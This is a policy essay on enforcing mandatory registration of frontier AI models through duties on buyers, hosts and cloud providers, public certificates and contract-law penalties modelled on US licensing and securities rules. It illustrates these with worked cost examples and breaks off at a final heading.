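# Enforcing mandatory AI model registration through procurement, cloud providers and commercial law

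## What model registration is and why it needs enforcing

Model registration is a legal requirement for the developer of an AI model to file certain information, about the model or about itself, with a government. The government keeps the filings in a registry, a central database, part of which may be public. Proposals for mandatory registration cover only the largest general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. New York will require registration from 1 January 2027, and its regulator opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

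In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) defines registration as a requirement that a person, company, property or product be known to a government agency before it can legally take part in the life of a jurisdiction. Governments have long used registration outside AI. Every car in the United States carries a unique identification number, makers of medical devices register with the Food and Drug Administration, and companies that sell pesticides must register them with the Environmental Protection Agency. Governments have required much less registration for AI. China registers algorithms and chatbots, and the EU's AI Act provides for a database of systems in high-risk uses, though the database holds mostly contact details. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the US government about very large models, but the Trump administration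 revoked it in January 2025.

### Frontier models and training compute

The term "frontier model" ordinarily means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. A law needs a more precise test, and legislators have mostly settled on the amount of computation used in training. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, by repeated calculation over a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of operations in that process, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A slow cluster of chips can reach the same total as a fast one by running for longer. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

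The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. Only a "large frontier developer" has to register, meaning one whose revenues, combined with those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

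Compute is a stand-in for capability and risk, which are what governments care about. It is practical because a developer can calculate it from its hardware and the length of the training run. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, a detailed design for a national registry that Hadfield co-wrote, also point to its weakness, which is that algorithms improve. The compute needed to reach a given standard has been halving every eight or nine months. At the faster rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about an eighth of that in two years, so increasingly capable models would fall below a fixed threshold.

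Their answer is to revise the thresholds regularly and to use several at once. A model would qualify if it met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or a fragment of one);
- at least 10^12 parameters active while the model runs;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the developer trained it mainly on data from a dangerous field such as biological weapons or cyberattack, or if someone has shown that it makes work in such a field easier.

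McKernon and colleagues set these numbers just above those of every model deployed before January 2024. Hadfield defends the threshold as marking the point beyond which the government doesn't know what companies are building, not the point where risk begins. The choice may otherwise look arbitrary, since nothing suggests that danger starts there.

### Registration is not a licence

A licence is permission from an authority, which examines the applicant or the product and may refuse, as it may with a doctor or a new drug. Registration only requires a developer to file the required information, and the registry does not judge whether the model is safe enough to release. McKernon and colleagues rule out both licensing and mandatory safety standards for the registry they propose. They argue that AI safety tests were too immature in 2024 for a government to know what a pass should mean. A licensing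 scheme would have slowed releases and enforced standards whose effects nobody understood. They allow that a registry could later become the basis for licensing, which is one reason a developer might be wary of it.

The distinction between registration and licensing is less clear once a government can suspend a registration. Hadfield describes suspension as an "off-switch". If one developer's filing disclosed a dangerous capability that other developers had not yet tested for, the government could suspend registrations and halt the use of the models concerned. An agency with that power ends up judging models on their merits after they are registered, whereas a licensing authority would judge them beforehand.

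### The 2023 proposal

The idea took its current form in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, in a short commentary titled *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023). Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, then led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that published the piece. Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher. They complained that governments knew only what the companies chose to tell them about these models, and that even the companies could only guess at what their rivals had.

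They proposed that each country set up a national registry for models above a threshold of size and capability, "near and slightly above" GPT-4. In the United States, a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run it, and existing law on export controls and sensitive information might let it start without new legislation. Developers would have to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data files. Penalties for inadequate or deceptive filings would include, at a minimum, removal from the registry. It would be unlawful for developers, other companies, individuals or governments to deploy an unregistered model or use its services.

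The three proposed that developers disclose to the government in confidence, whereas the draft of the EU's AI Act then under discussion would have put details of such models in a public database. Confidentiality protects trade secrets, so developers lose less by filing, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking what a company has filed. Hadfield accepts this because registration is meant to inform the government, and legislators can adopt rules on public transparency alongside it.

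Hadfield and colleagues expected that most people who complied would be those who meant no harm. They saw this as a benefit because, if the duty is light, anyone who evades it draws attention to themselves and merits a closer look from law enforcement. But an evader draws attention only if somebody notices that the model exists and is unregistered.

### What a developer would file

McKernon and colleagues specify each item the filing would contain. A developer would have to register a model before giving the public access to it, either directly or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The filing would begin with the developer's legal name, business registration number, address and contacts, and a unique name for each version of the model. It would also state which parts of the model, if any, the developer had published.

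The technical part would give the number of parameters and the training compute, each accurate to within 10%, and the amount of training data, accurate to within 5%. It would list the types of data, such as text, images or biological sequences, and describe the architecture in enough detail for an expert to tell the model from similar ones, but not enough to copy it. The developer would also describe its security measures, the model's main uses and how it monitors the model after release. It would report the results of any safety or capability tests it had already run, but would not have to run new ones.

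Developers would not have to disclose the sources or copyright status of their training data, because companies would fight such a rule and delay the registry. They also would not have to disclose where their data centres are, because a leak could guide saboteurs or spies. But they would have to report the total computing capacity of the clusters they used and name any cloud provider, so a regulator could compare the filing with the provider's records.

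To reduce the work, a developer could register related versions as one family. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's previous maximum in size, compute or data by some margin, such as 20%. The developer would confirm or correct its entries twice a year.

Almost all of this would stay confidential. The public could see only whether a given developer had registered a given model, and each registered model would have a unique registration number. Without this public record, nobody outside the government could check whether a model was registered. New York's filing requires much less information. It covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but not their models.

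### Why a developer might not register

Even a light duty costs something, and the developer gets little in return. McKernon and colleagues name two reasons to stay away: the time that filing takes, and the wish to avoid further regulation. A simple inequality helps to show what a law has to overcome. It is an illustration, and none of the proposals contains it. A developer that weighs only money will register if

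**C < p × (F + S) + A**

The terms are as follows.

- **C** is the cost of registering. It includes staff time, fees, the risk that confidential material leaks, and whatever the developer expects to lose from later rules that its own filing might prompt.
- **p** is the chance that the regulator detects the unregistered model.
- **F** is the fine that follows detection. McKernon and colleagues would set it as a percentage of annual turnover or as a daily sum. The New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of the state's code that creates the duty to register, sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a filing, or $365,000 for a full year.
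- **S** is the value of the sales that the developer loses after detection, because the government orders it to stop or because customers leave.
- **A** is the value of the sales that it loses because customers ask for a registration number and it has none to give.

In an invented example, registering costs a developer $2 million, including the expected burden of later rules. If the developer stays unregistered, it has a 10% chance of being detected, which would bring a $365,000 fine and $5 million in lost sales. If no customer asks for a registration number, staying unregistered carries an expected loss of about $537,000, so the developer does not register. To change that decision through the fine alone, a legislature would have to raise the fine above $15 million. Customers who asked for a registration number would have the same effect if they put a little under $1.5 million of sales at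 stake.

If the chance of detection falls to 1%, the fine needed to change the developer's decision rises to $195 million, thirteen times as much. The sales that customers would have to put at stake rise only to about $1.95 million, an increase of a third, because p multiplies F and S but not A. If a customer refuses to buy a model without a registration number, the developer loses the sale whether or not the regulator knows the model exists.

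This is the main attraction of third-party checks, which legally require someone other than the developer to confirm that a model is registered. McKernon and colleagues would enforce registration primarily through such checks and secondarily through fines. They note that the strength of public enforcement depends on its budget and number of auditors, and cite the US tax authority as a recent example. Hadfield adds that a duty on buyers also reaches foreign developers, who will need a registration number just as domestic developers do if they want customers in the country.

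The attraction of registering, A, is large only if customers ask whether a model is registered, and a customer has little reason to ask unless it fears a penalty of its own or cares about registration for some other reason. The customer therefore faces a smaller version of the developer's choice, with its own chance of detection and its own fine. A buyer who can choose among several registered models usually gains little from an unregistered one, which helps the regulator. A is zero for a developer that doesn't sell its model, such as one that keeps it for internal use or releases it as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download for free. In those cases, the only incentives to register come from p, F and any sales the developer makes of other things.

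### Where a check can sit

A government can enforce registration through the developer, the compute provider, the seller or the buyer. The simplest approach is for the regulator to look for developers that have not filed and penalise them. New York has chosen this approach, and its law imposes no duties on anyone else.

A compute provider is a company, usually a cloud provider, that rents out computing power for training or running models. It deals with the developer before there is a product to sell. It can raise p by reporting an unregistered customer, or it can refuse to serve that customer, which imposes a loss that, like A, does not require the regulator to act first.

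Sellers supply a developer's model to the final customer, such as a software company that builds the model into its product or a phone maker that ships it on its devices. Buyers may be businesses, individuals or governments. A ban on the sale and use of unregistered models puts duties on both sellers and buyers, whereas a procurement rule binds only the government as a buyer. Denying contract rights to unregistered developers involves no inspector. Registration comes up when a developer sues to collect on a contract, or earlier, if a lawyer for either side asks about it before signing.

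## The case for banning the sale and use of unregistered models

A ban on sale and use would make registration a condition of doing business. It would be illegal for a developer to offer an unregistered model above the threshold, for a software company to build it into a product, or for a hospital or bank to run it. Hadfield and colleagues proposed such a ban in 2023 and expected customers and service providers to ask developers for evidence of registration. McKernon and colleagues later worked out how the ban could operate, with fines as a secondary penalty.

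An agency acting alone has to find the developer, establish how much compute it used and collect a fine, possibly from a company abroad. A buyer already deals with the developer and reads its contract, so it can easily ask whether the model is registered. The agency can then spend its time on buyers, which are easier to inspect than a secretive developer. A hospital has an address, an accounts department and a list of the software it pays for, and inspectors need only visit a sample of hospitals. McKernon and colleagues argue that a duty on buyers spreads enforcement across the market, so the government needs fewer inspectors. Employers, banks and pharmacies already have similar duties to check the people they deal with. The ban also protects developers that comply, because competitors cannot skip registration and use the savings to undercut them.

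When a model passes through several businesses, its registration may be checked several times. Suppose three companies handle a model in turn and each has an even chance of checking its registration. If they act independently, the chance that nobody checks is one in eight. If the second and third companies rely on the first to check, that chance rises to one in two. The benefit of having several businesses involved therefore depends largely on whether the law requires buyers to check registration themselves or lets them rely on the seller's assurance.

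### The public list and the certificate

To check for itself whether a model is registered, a buyer needs a public record. McKernon and colleagues would make the public part of their registry a searchable list. The list would also have to show whether each registration is still in force, so that buyers could find out about suspensions.

They also propose a digital certificate for each model, similar to those that secure websites. A website's certificate is a file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key and is signed by an organisation that browsers trust. The browser checks the signature and requires the site to prove that it holds the matching secret key, so an impostor can't pass as the site by copying the certificate. For a model, the government would sign the certificate, which would link the registration number to the developer's key. A customer's software could then automatically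 confirm that it is dealing with the developer that holds the number. Developers could display a logo for ordinary users, though a logo is easier to forge.

The certificate can prove which company is answering a request, but not which model. A customer that sends requests to a developer's servers receives only the output, so a developer could register one model and serve a larger one under the same registration number. Hadfield notes that outside testers already can't easily tell whether a developer has altered a model since they tested it, or which model handled their request. Buyers can check whether a developer has registered, but detecting a false registration takes a regulator with access to the developer's records.

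### Warranties, fines and a delay

McKernon and colleagues expect large customers to ask the developer for a contractual warranty that its model is either registered or demonstrably outside the registry's criteria. The developer would be liable if this proved untrue, which puts the risk on the party that knows the facts. The warranty protects the customer less if the developer has few assets or if the customer would have to sue it abroad.

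Customers that ignored the duty would pay fines. Individuals and organisations with minor violations would pay a fixed sum or a small percentage of turnover, and large organisations could pay a substantial percentage. McKernon and colleagues leave the percentages open, but they want the fine to reflect both the customer's turnover and how much it used the model. Turnover alone would be a crude measure. At 3%, a hospital group with revenues of $1 billion could owe $30 million for failing to check the registration number of one minor tool.

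They favour turnover-based fines for developers because no fixed sum suits both the small academic teams and the very rich companies that produce large models. The EU already has fines of this kind for breaches of its rules on general-purpose models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, since 2 August 2026.

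Fines on that scale weaken the argument for involving buyers. In the earlier example of a developer with a 10% chance of detection, the fine alone had to exceed $15 million to make registration worthwhile, and the EU's maximum starts at roughly that amount. At a 1% chance, the fine had to exceed $195 million, and a 3% fine reaches that amount only if the developer's turnover is at least $6.5 billion. The duty on buyers therefore adds most where detection is unlikely or the developer is not among the largest.

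The fine needed to make a buyer comply is much smaller before it signs a contract than after it has come to rely on an unregistered model. Suppose that looking up a model's registration number costs $50 in staff time and that a buyer that doesn't check has a 1% chance of being caught. Any fine above $5,000 makes the check worthwhile. But if the buyer already relies on an unregistered model and would have to spend $200,000 to replace it, the fine must exceed $20 million to make replacement worthwhile.

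McKernon and colleagues suggest, with good reason, that the duty apply to buyers only 6 to 12 months after the registry opens. The delay would give the government time to explain the rules and show people how to verify a model. Companies could use it to find out which models they depend on and to add a right to leave any contract whose model loses its registration. McKernon and colleagues would have a national government run the scheme, because they doubt that a state or city has enough authority over all the businesses involved.

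### One model, from developer to hospital

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model above the threshold and sells access to a reseller, a role that some cloud marketplaces play. The reseller supplies a software company, which uses the model in a program that drafts discharge letters, and a hospital buys the program. McKernon and colleagues set out a general duty to verify but do not divide liability among the parties in such a chain. The table shows how the duty might work here, with one workable division of liability.

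| Business | What it must do | If the number is false | If the government withdraws the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Register before release; give customers the number and a warranty | Pays the fine for not registering and compensates the reseller | Stops supply and warns customers |
| Reseller | Look up the number; match it to the developer and version; keep a dated record | Pays a fine if it did not look or ignored a mismatch | Stops selling; pays a fine for later sales |
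| Software company | Look up the number; tell the hospital which model the program uses | Pays a fine on the same terms; can claim against the reseller | Changes the model or turns the feature off |
| Hospital | Ask which model is inside; look up the number | Pays a fine only if it did not ask or look | Stops using the feature by a set date |

The table is based on the assumption that a careful buyer would not be liable. A legislature could instead choose strict liability, under which the hospital would pay even if the developer had deceived everyone. Hadfield's version fits the milder rule, since she would penalise buyers that fail to verify a registration. Under that rule, a dated record of the search would be a good defence, and whoever committed a fraud would bear its cost.

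Searching the list will expose a made-up registration number, because nothing will come up, but a number taken from another company's model will bring up that model's name. The hospital is the most likely to miss the wrong name, because it knows the program by its brand and may never have heard of the model inside. Some programs also switch between several models to save money, so the software company would need to keep a current list of numbers for its customers. A lighter rule would let the hospital rely on the software company's written confirmation, which would mean less work for the hospital but one fewer independent check.

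### When the government withdraws a number

Hadfield's "off-switch" depends on buyers learning quickly that a registration is no longer valid. She suggests that software might check the registration at every request to the model. If the hospital produces 20,000 letters a day with one request each, that means 20,000 checks a day, and a failure at the registry could stop the letters. Certificates that expire after a day would need only one check each night, though a suspended model might keep running for up to a day.

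The United States has had one case of a government halting a widely used model at short notice, though it used export controls rather than a registry. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, from giving any foreign national access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company disabled both models for every customer that night. Moon (2026) reported in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* that access was due to return on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

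The order worked without any checks by buyers because Anthropic ran the models and obeyed. When a model is closed and its developer is within the government's reach, ordering the developer to act is simpler than requiring each customer to check. A duty on buyers to check becomes useful when the developer is abroad or refuses to comply.

The case also shows how a sudden withdrawal can harm customers. A hospital whose software relied on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model on a Friday evening without notice. A registration law could reserve immediate suspension for serious danger and allow, say, 60 days before suspension when a developer has only missed one of its twice-yearly confirmations. It could also set out the grounds for suspension and a right of appeal. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a fair and transparent process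 set out in statute.

### Who must know that a model is above the threshold

Buyers would only have to check models that qualify for the registry, but they can't see how much compute went into a model, and McKernon and colleagues would keep that figure confidential. If a model has no registration number, a buyer can't tell whether the developer broke the law or trained a model too small to need one.

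Buyers can't reliably tell from a model's performance whether it must be registered. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that compute thresholds will become less effective as developers rely less on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. A buyer may therefore come across a very capable model that lawfully has no registration number. Conversely, under one of McKernon and colleagues' criteria, a smaller model must be registered once someone shows that it makes work in a dangerous field easier. A hospital could buy a model in March that needs no registration and find in June that it now does, though nobody has changed the model.

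Official lists give buyers some help. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. A provider is to notify the authorities within two weeks of meeting the threshold for that category. A buyer can confirm from this list that the authorities know of a model. If a model is missing, however, the buyer can't tell whether it is below the threshold or its provider failed to notify the authorities.

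A regulator could also publish a list of models it has found to be above the threshold and unregistered, and fine only the buyers that use a listed model. This would be fair and easy to follow, but the regulator would have to find each model first. That would remove the advantage of binding buyers, which is that a developer loses sales even if the regulator has never heard of its model.

The warranty is a better solution. The law could require every seller of a general-purpose model to state in writing either the model's registration number or that the model falls below the threshold. Only the developer has the figures, so the developer would be responsible for a false statement. A buyer would meet its duty by obtaining the statement and looking up any number in it. However, small developers, which are otherwise exempt from the registry, would also have to make a declaration.

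### Updates and fine-tuning

A registration number has to identify a model that keeps changing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that developers update their models' parameters almost weekly and concludes that "the model" is a poor unit for regulation. If each update needed a new number, the hospital would have to repeat its check almost every week.

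McKernon and colleagues deal with this through model families. For a minor update, the developer would report only the new version's name, so the hospital could keep using the family's number. A version released more than two years after the first registration would need a new family, because better training methods can make a later model far more capable at the same size. All versions in a family would also have to meet the same security requirements and be equally open, which discourages developers from putting all their models into one family.

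Registering a whole model family under one number would make it hard for the government to suspend only one product. Kahn describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos with safeguards that block its strongest cybersecurity abilities. If one number covered both, a flaw in Fable's safeguards could cause Mythos's customers to lose access too. Separate numbers would allow a narrower suspension, but buyers would have more numbers to follow.

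Customers change models too. Suppose the developer used 2 × 10^26 operations to train the model in the hospital's program, and the software company used another 10^22 to fine-tune it on medical letters. The fine-tuning would add 0.005% to the training compute. Under the 20% rule for a full new entry, the company could do 4,000 times as much fine-tuning before the rule applied. Yet McKernon and colleagues themselves observe that a little fine-tuning can change a model greatly. Their example is GPT-3, which only continued a text until OpenAI fine-tuned it into a conversational system. They would also require a full entry after a large jump in a dangerous capability, but they concede that reliable tests for this do not yet exist.

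Most customers that modify a model could sensibly be required to keep the original registration number and disclose the modification. The software company would be responsible for its own changes, and a suspension of the original would also cover the modified version. A government could avoid many of these problems by registering companies instead of models. Buyers would then have a short list of names to check, and weekly updates would not matter. But the government could no longer suspend one model without shutting out everything else the company sells.

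### Why businesses and not individual users

The proposed duty on buyers has narrowed since 2023, when Hadfield and colleagues wanted it to cover individuals too. McKernon and colleagues kept the possibility of fining individuals but thought prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot would be a poor use of public money. Hadfield's 2026 article applies the duty to commercial purchasers.

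The narrower duty is almost as effective where a business stands between the developer and the public. If a phone maker checks a model before installing it on ten million phones, the phones' owners don't need to. The phone maker also has lawyers, can negotiate a warranty and has assets that a regulator can seize. McKernon and colleagues have such companies in mind, including makers of phones, search engines and software.

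A developer that sells subscriptions to individuals through its own website has no such customer. The ban on sale still applies, but the regulator can enforce it only against the developer. If the developer is abroad, a legislature could extend the duty to the app stores and payment companies that connect it with users. These are also businesses, and there are few enough of them for a regulator to supervise.

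### Open-weight models

The ban is weakest for open-weight models, which may have no seller and which users can run on their own or rented machines. Developers would have to register these models before publishing them, because they lose control of them afterwards. A developer that complies can put the registration number on the download page for users to check as they would any other. Problems arise when a developer publishes without registering, or when the government later withdraws a registration.

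A developer that gives its model away has no sales to lose, and withdrawing its registration achieves little because copies on private machines keep running without contact with the developer or the registry. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that if an open model proves dangerous, there is no single point at which anyone can cut off access to it. Users can also alter their copies. McKernon and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers cheaply removed the safety training from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

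Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads such a model for internal use should have to check its registration. She says that present open-weight models are considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so fall below the frontier, but they were already close to the registry's proposed threshold in 2024. McKernon and colleagues identify Llama 3.1 405B, another Meta model, as having the most training data of any model at the time, about 1.6 × 10^13 tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, so with 405 billion parameters its training took about

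**6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^13) ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP**

The threshold of 10^26 is only about two and a half times higher.

#### Duties on hosts

A legislature could require websites that host models to refuse to publish a large model unless the uploader gives a registration number or declares that the model falls below the threshold. A host can verify more than an ordinary buyer can because it has the file. A model with 10^12 parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which a host could hardly overlook. The file doesn't show how much compute was used in training, but a host that knows the amount of training data can estimate it.

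Hosts could also recognise exact copies of a withdrawn model by their hash, a short code calculated from a file. But changing even one parameter changes the hash, so hosts would miss fine-tuned and compressed copies unless the uploader disclosed their source. People can also use a host abroad or pass files directly to one another.

In the United States, a duty on hosts might face a constitutional challenge because it would restrict what people may publish. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines a stronger policy, government approval before a model's release, and finds that it raises novel questions under US law, including the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Registration should be easier to defend because the government doesn't judge the model. But an order to remove a model that the public can already download would look more like censorship than a filing requirement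 does.

#### Duties on commercial users

Many organisations that use the largest open-weight models will need to pay someone to run them. A model with two terabytes of parameters would need 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or seven if compressed to a quarter of its size. A company that runs the model for paying customers is a seller, so the ban can apply to it in full.

A business that runs its own copy of an unregistered model is harder to catch. It has no supplier and no invoice, so an inspector would have to examine its computers or hear from an employee. The law would need to forbid commercial use as well as purchase. A bank or hospital with a compliance department would probably obey, because it has much to lose and can choose a registered model instead. The rule would do little to stop criminals or private enthusiasts.

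These duties pressure a developer only if it cares about commercial use. Many do. Some companies, for example, publish one model to attract customers for another. Hadfield mentions Mistral, a French developer that publishes some models but keeps its most advanced ones proprietary. A legislature could bar a company from selling any of its models until it has registered every model it has published. This would not affect a developer with nothing to sell in the country.

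Open-weight models also stay in use after their developers lose interest in them. If a developer goes bankrupt, nobody will file the twice-yearly confirmations of its registry entries, and thousands of businesses could end up using a model whose registration has lapsed through no fault of theirs. The law could keep such entries valid unless the government suspends them for a stated reason, or it could let a host or a large user take over the filing.

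To be useful, government action on an open-weight model has to come before the model is published. McKernon and colleagues say that effective regulation would have to verify the safety of open models before release, and to a higher standard than for closed ones. Their registry would not do this, since a developer could file and publish on the same day. A compulsory 30-day wait between filing and publication would give officials time to read the filing, but letting them forbid the release would turn registration into licensing.

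## The case for tying contract rights and legal protection to registration

A duty on buyers works only if somebody inspects them. A legislature can avoid the need for inspections by denying developers of unregistered models the help of the courts. If a customer stopped paying for an unregistered model, the developer could not sue for the money. Under a stronger rule, the customer could also sue to recover what it had already paid. No official would have to find the model, because a customer disputing a large bill has its own reason to search the registry.

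US law already ties contract rights or legal protection to registration for builders, sellers of securities, brokers and out-of-state companies. The rules differ greatly in severity, and applying any of them to AI models is an inference.

### Builders without a licence

California's rule for building contractors is among the harshest. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 7031* (2025), a contractor that needed a licence cannot sue for payment unless it held one throughout the work, regardless of the merits of its claim. The customer can also sue to recover everything it has paid. If the customer disputes the licence, the contractor must prove it with a certificate from the state licensing board.

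The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 678* (2001) gave customers the right to recover money they had already paid to unlicensed contractors. Before that, the section stopped these contractors from suing but gave customers no refund. The refund covers the full amount paid. In FindLaw's *White v. Cridlebaugh, No. F053843* (2009), a case over a retirement home, a California court refused to deduct anything for the materials and services the contractor had supplied.

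For AI, the refund would probably matter more than the bar on suing. A developer that sells access to a model can ask for payment in advance and cut off a customer that doesn't pay, so it seldom needs a court to collect.

California also applies the rule to outsiders and intermediaries. In *Hydrotech Systems v. Oasis Waterpark* (1991), the Supreme Court of California refused to exempt an out-of-state company suing over a single job. Murai (2022) writes in *Court Bars Licensed Contractor From Seeking Compensation for Work Performed* that a licensed contractor cannot charge for an unlicensed subcontractor's work. If the same rule covered AI, a software company that built an unregistered model into its program might be unable to charge a hospital for that part of the product. The company would then have good reason to check that a model is registered before using it.

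### Unregistered securities and unregistered brokers

A company that sells securities to the American public must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission unless an exemption applies. If it fails to register, section 12(a)(1) of the Securities Act lets the buyer return the security and recover the price with interest, less any income the security has produced. The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities arising in connection with prospectuses and communications*, which contains this section, lets a seller defend itself by proving that it took reasonable care if it made a misleading statement, but not if it failed to register. The buyer must sue within one year of the violation and within three years of the start of the public offering. Any clause in which the buyer gives up these rights is void.

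This remedy is milder than California's because both sides return what they received. In California, an owner who hires an unlicensed contractor keeps the building and also gets back the money they paid.

The Securities Exchange Act requires brokers to register. Under section 29(b), a contract made in violation of the Act is void "as regards the rights of" the violator, and the other party can choose to end the contract or keep it. In *Regional Properties, Inc. v. Financial and Real Estate Consulting Company* (1982), two property developers had hired a securities broker to set up partnerships and sell shares in them, then discovered that the broker had never registered. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that section 29(b) implicitly allows the innocent party to ask a court to undo such a contract. The federal district court in Connecticut later cited that decision, along with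 another in which a court had voided a contract for breach of a registration requirement.

Section 29 also protects outsiders who buy a debt in good faith. According to the U.S. Code, they can still collect it unless they actually knew of the violation. This keeps credit available, but it gives lenders little reason to ask whether a broker has registered. An AI law could withhold the protection from any lender that failed to search the public list.

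### Companies from another state

The rule for companies that do business outside their home state is the mildest. Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* that firms must register with a state to sue and be sued in its courts, and that without this access both sides would be less willing to sign contracts. In the usual form of the rule, an unregistered company can't start a lawsuit in the state, but its customers can still sue it and its contracts remain valid. The company can register late and then bring its claim.

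### A $40 million contract

Suppose an insurer agrees to pay a developer $40 million for two years' access to a model above the registration threshold, in installments of $10 million at the end of every six months. After 18 months, the insurer has paid $20 million and the third installment is due. It then discovers that the developer never registered the model, and it refuses to pay. The table shows roughly what would happen if a legislature adapted each of the four rules to AI models.

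| Rule adapted | Can the developer collect the $10 million now due? | Can the insurer recover the $20 million it paid? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed builders | No, even if it registers now | Yes, with no deduction for 18 months' use |
| Unregistered securities | Yes, unless the insurer undid the sale in time | Only by suing within a year of the sale, and less the value of its use |
| Unregistered brokers | No, but a lender that bought the debt in good faith could | Perhaps; a court would consider what the insurer had received |
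| Out-of-state companies | Yes, once it registers | No |

The securities rule fits this contract poorly because the insurer can't return 18 months of answers from a model the way an investor can return shares. The insurer has received service worth $30 million at the contract price and has paid $20 million, so a court that deducted the value of that service would order no refund.

The builders' rule would be a strong deterrent. The developer would lose $30 million for service it had already supplied, most of which the customer had already paid. In the earlier example, where registration cost $2 million, a developer expected to lose only about $537,000 by staying unregistered. A 5% chance of losing $30 million to this one customer adds $1.5 million, raising the expected loss to about $2.04 million. That is just enough to make registration worthwhile, even though the regulator is no more likely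 to find the model.

That calculation holds only if the insurer could enforce a judgment. A developer abroad with no assets in the country could ignore an order to repay. Its contracts might also require disputes to be heard in a foreign court under foreign law. A legislature could void such clauses, as Congress did with waivers by buyers of securities.

If the legislature declared all contracts for unregistered models void, the insurer would suffer too. It could not demand the last six months of service, and it might lose the clauses that keep its data confidential or the developer's warranty that the model was registered. It might not get its $20 million back either, since courts ordinarily refuse to order repayment under a contract that is void on grounds of public policy. The wording of section 29(b) avoids most of these problems because it removes only the violator's rights.

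The law would also have to deal with corporate groups, which can switch the company that is party to a contract. In *EdgePoint v. Apothecare*, a case before the First Circuit, another federal appeals court, a financial adviser sent a pharmacy company a revised fee agreement that named a different EdgePoint company as the contracting party, without pointing out the change. An AI developer could similarly register a model through one subsidiary and sell it through another. A simpler rule would make the right to payment depend on whether anyone had registered the model, whichever company sold it.

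### If the law does not mention contracts

Many registration laws set a fine without specifying what happens to contracts. US courts then often turn to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of contract law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and lawyers. Section 181 covers promises to pay someone for an act that the law prohibits them from doing because they lack a licence or registration. Such a promise is unenforceable if the requirement has a regulatory purpose and the public policy behind it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing the promise.

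In a dispute with the insurer, the developer would first argue that nothing prohibited the sale. A law that requires a developer to file a form, with a fine for each day it doesn't, may not forbid it to supply the model in the meantime. If the court agreed, section 181 would not apply. The ban on sale that Hadfield and colleagues proposed in 2023 would rule out this argument.

The developer could also argue that registration has no regulatory purpose. Courts distinguish regulatory licences from those that only raise revenue. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong associates regulatory licences with a test of ability, such as a bar exam, and classes licences that ensure a practitioner has an address where a client can serve legal papers as revenue licences. A registry that collects little more than names and addresses looks similar to the latter. Requiring developers to report a model's size, capabilities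 and safety tests would be much easier to defend as regulatory, even though no official judges the answers. Courts look at the whole scheme, so a statement of purpose in the statute would help.

The court would then weigh the two interests using the factors in Section 178 of the *Restatement*. These include the parties' justified expectations, the size of any loss, how serious and deliberate the misconduct was, and whether refusing to enforce the promise would further the policy. The insurer has received the service it bought and the developer stands to lose $10 million, which favors enforcement. Against enforcement, the developer may have hidden the model on purpose, and the contract is for that same model.

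When a statute already sets penalties, courts often treat that as a reason not to add another. In one California case about a licence under the state's Agricultural Code, reported by FindLaw, the court noted that the code provided for criminal charges, injunctions and a $500 civil penalty, but did not stop an unlicensed party from suing. The Property Insurance Coverage Law Blog describes a similar decision about a public adjuster, who handles insurance claims for policyholders. The statute allowed penalties of up to $2,000 per violation, and the court assumed that the legislature meant those remedies to apply. A developer could make the same argument about New York's daily fine, and add that the state gives private parties no right to sue over a missing filing.

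Not all courts are so cautious. In the District of Columbia Court of Appeals' *Cevern, Inc. v. Ferbish* (1995), the majority refused to enforce a home improvement contract although the regulations didn't provide for that result. It drew no inference from the omission, since legislatures seldom mention unenforceability even where courts find it. So a court could decide the $10 million claim either way. It would probably make the insurer pay if the developer had missed a deadline by accident, and might well refuse if the developer had concealed a model that it had no right to sell. A penalty that uncertain would lead few developers to register, so a legislature that wants to use contract law to encourage registration should write the consequence into the statute.

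### Buyers who knew

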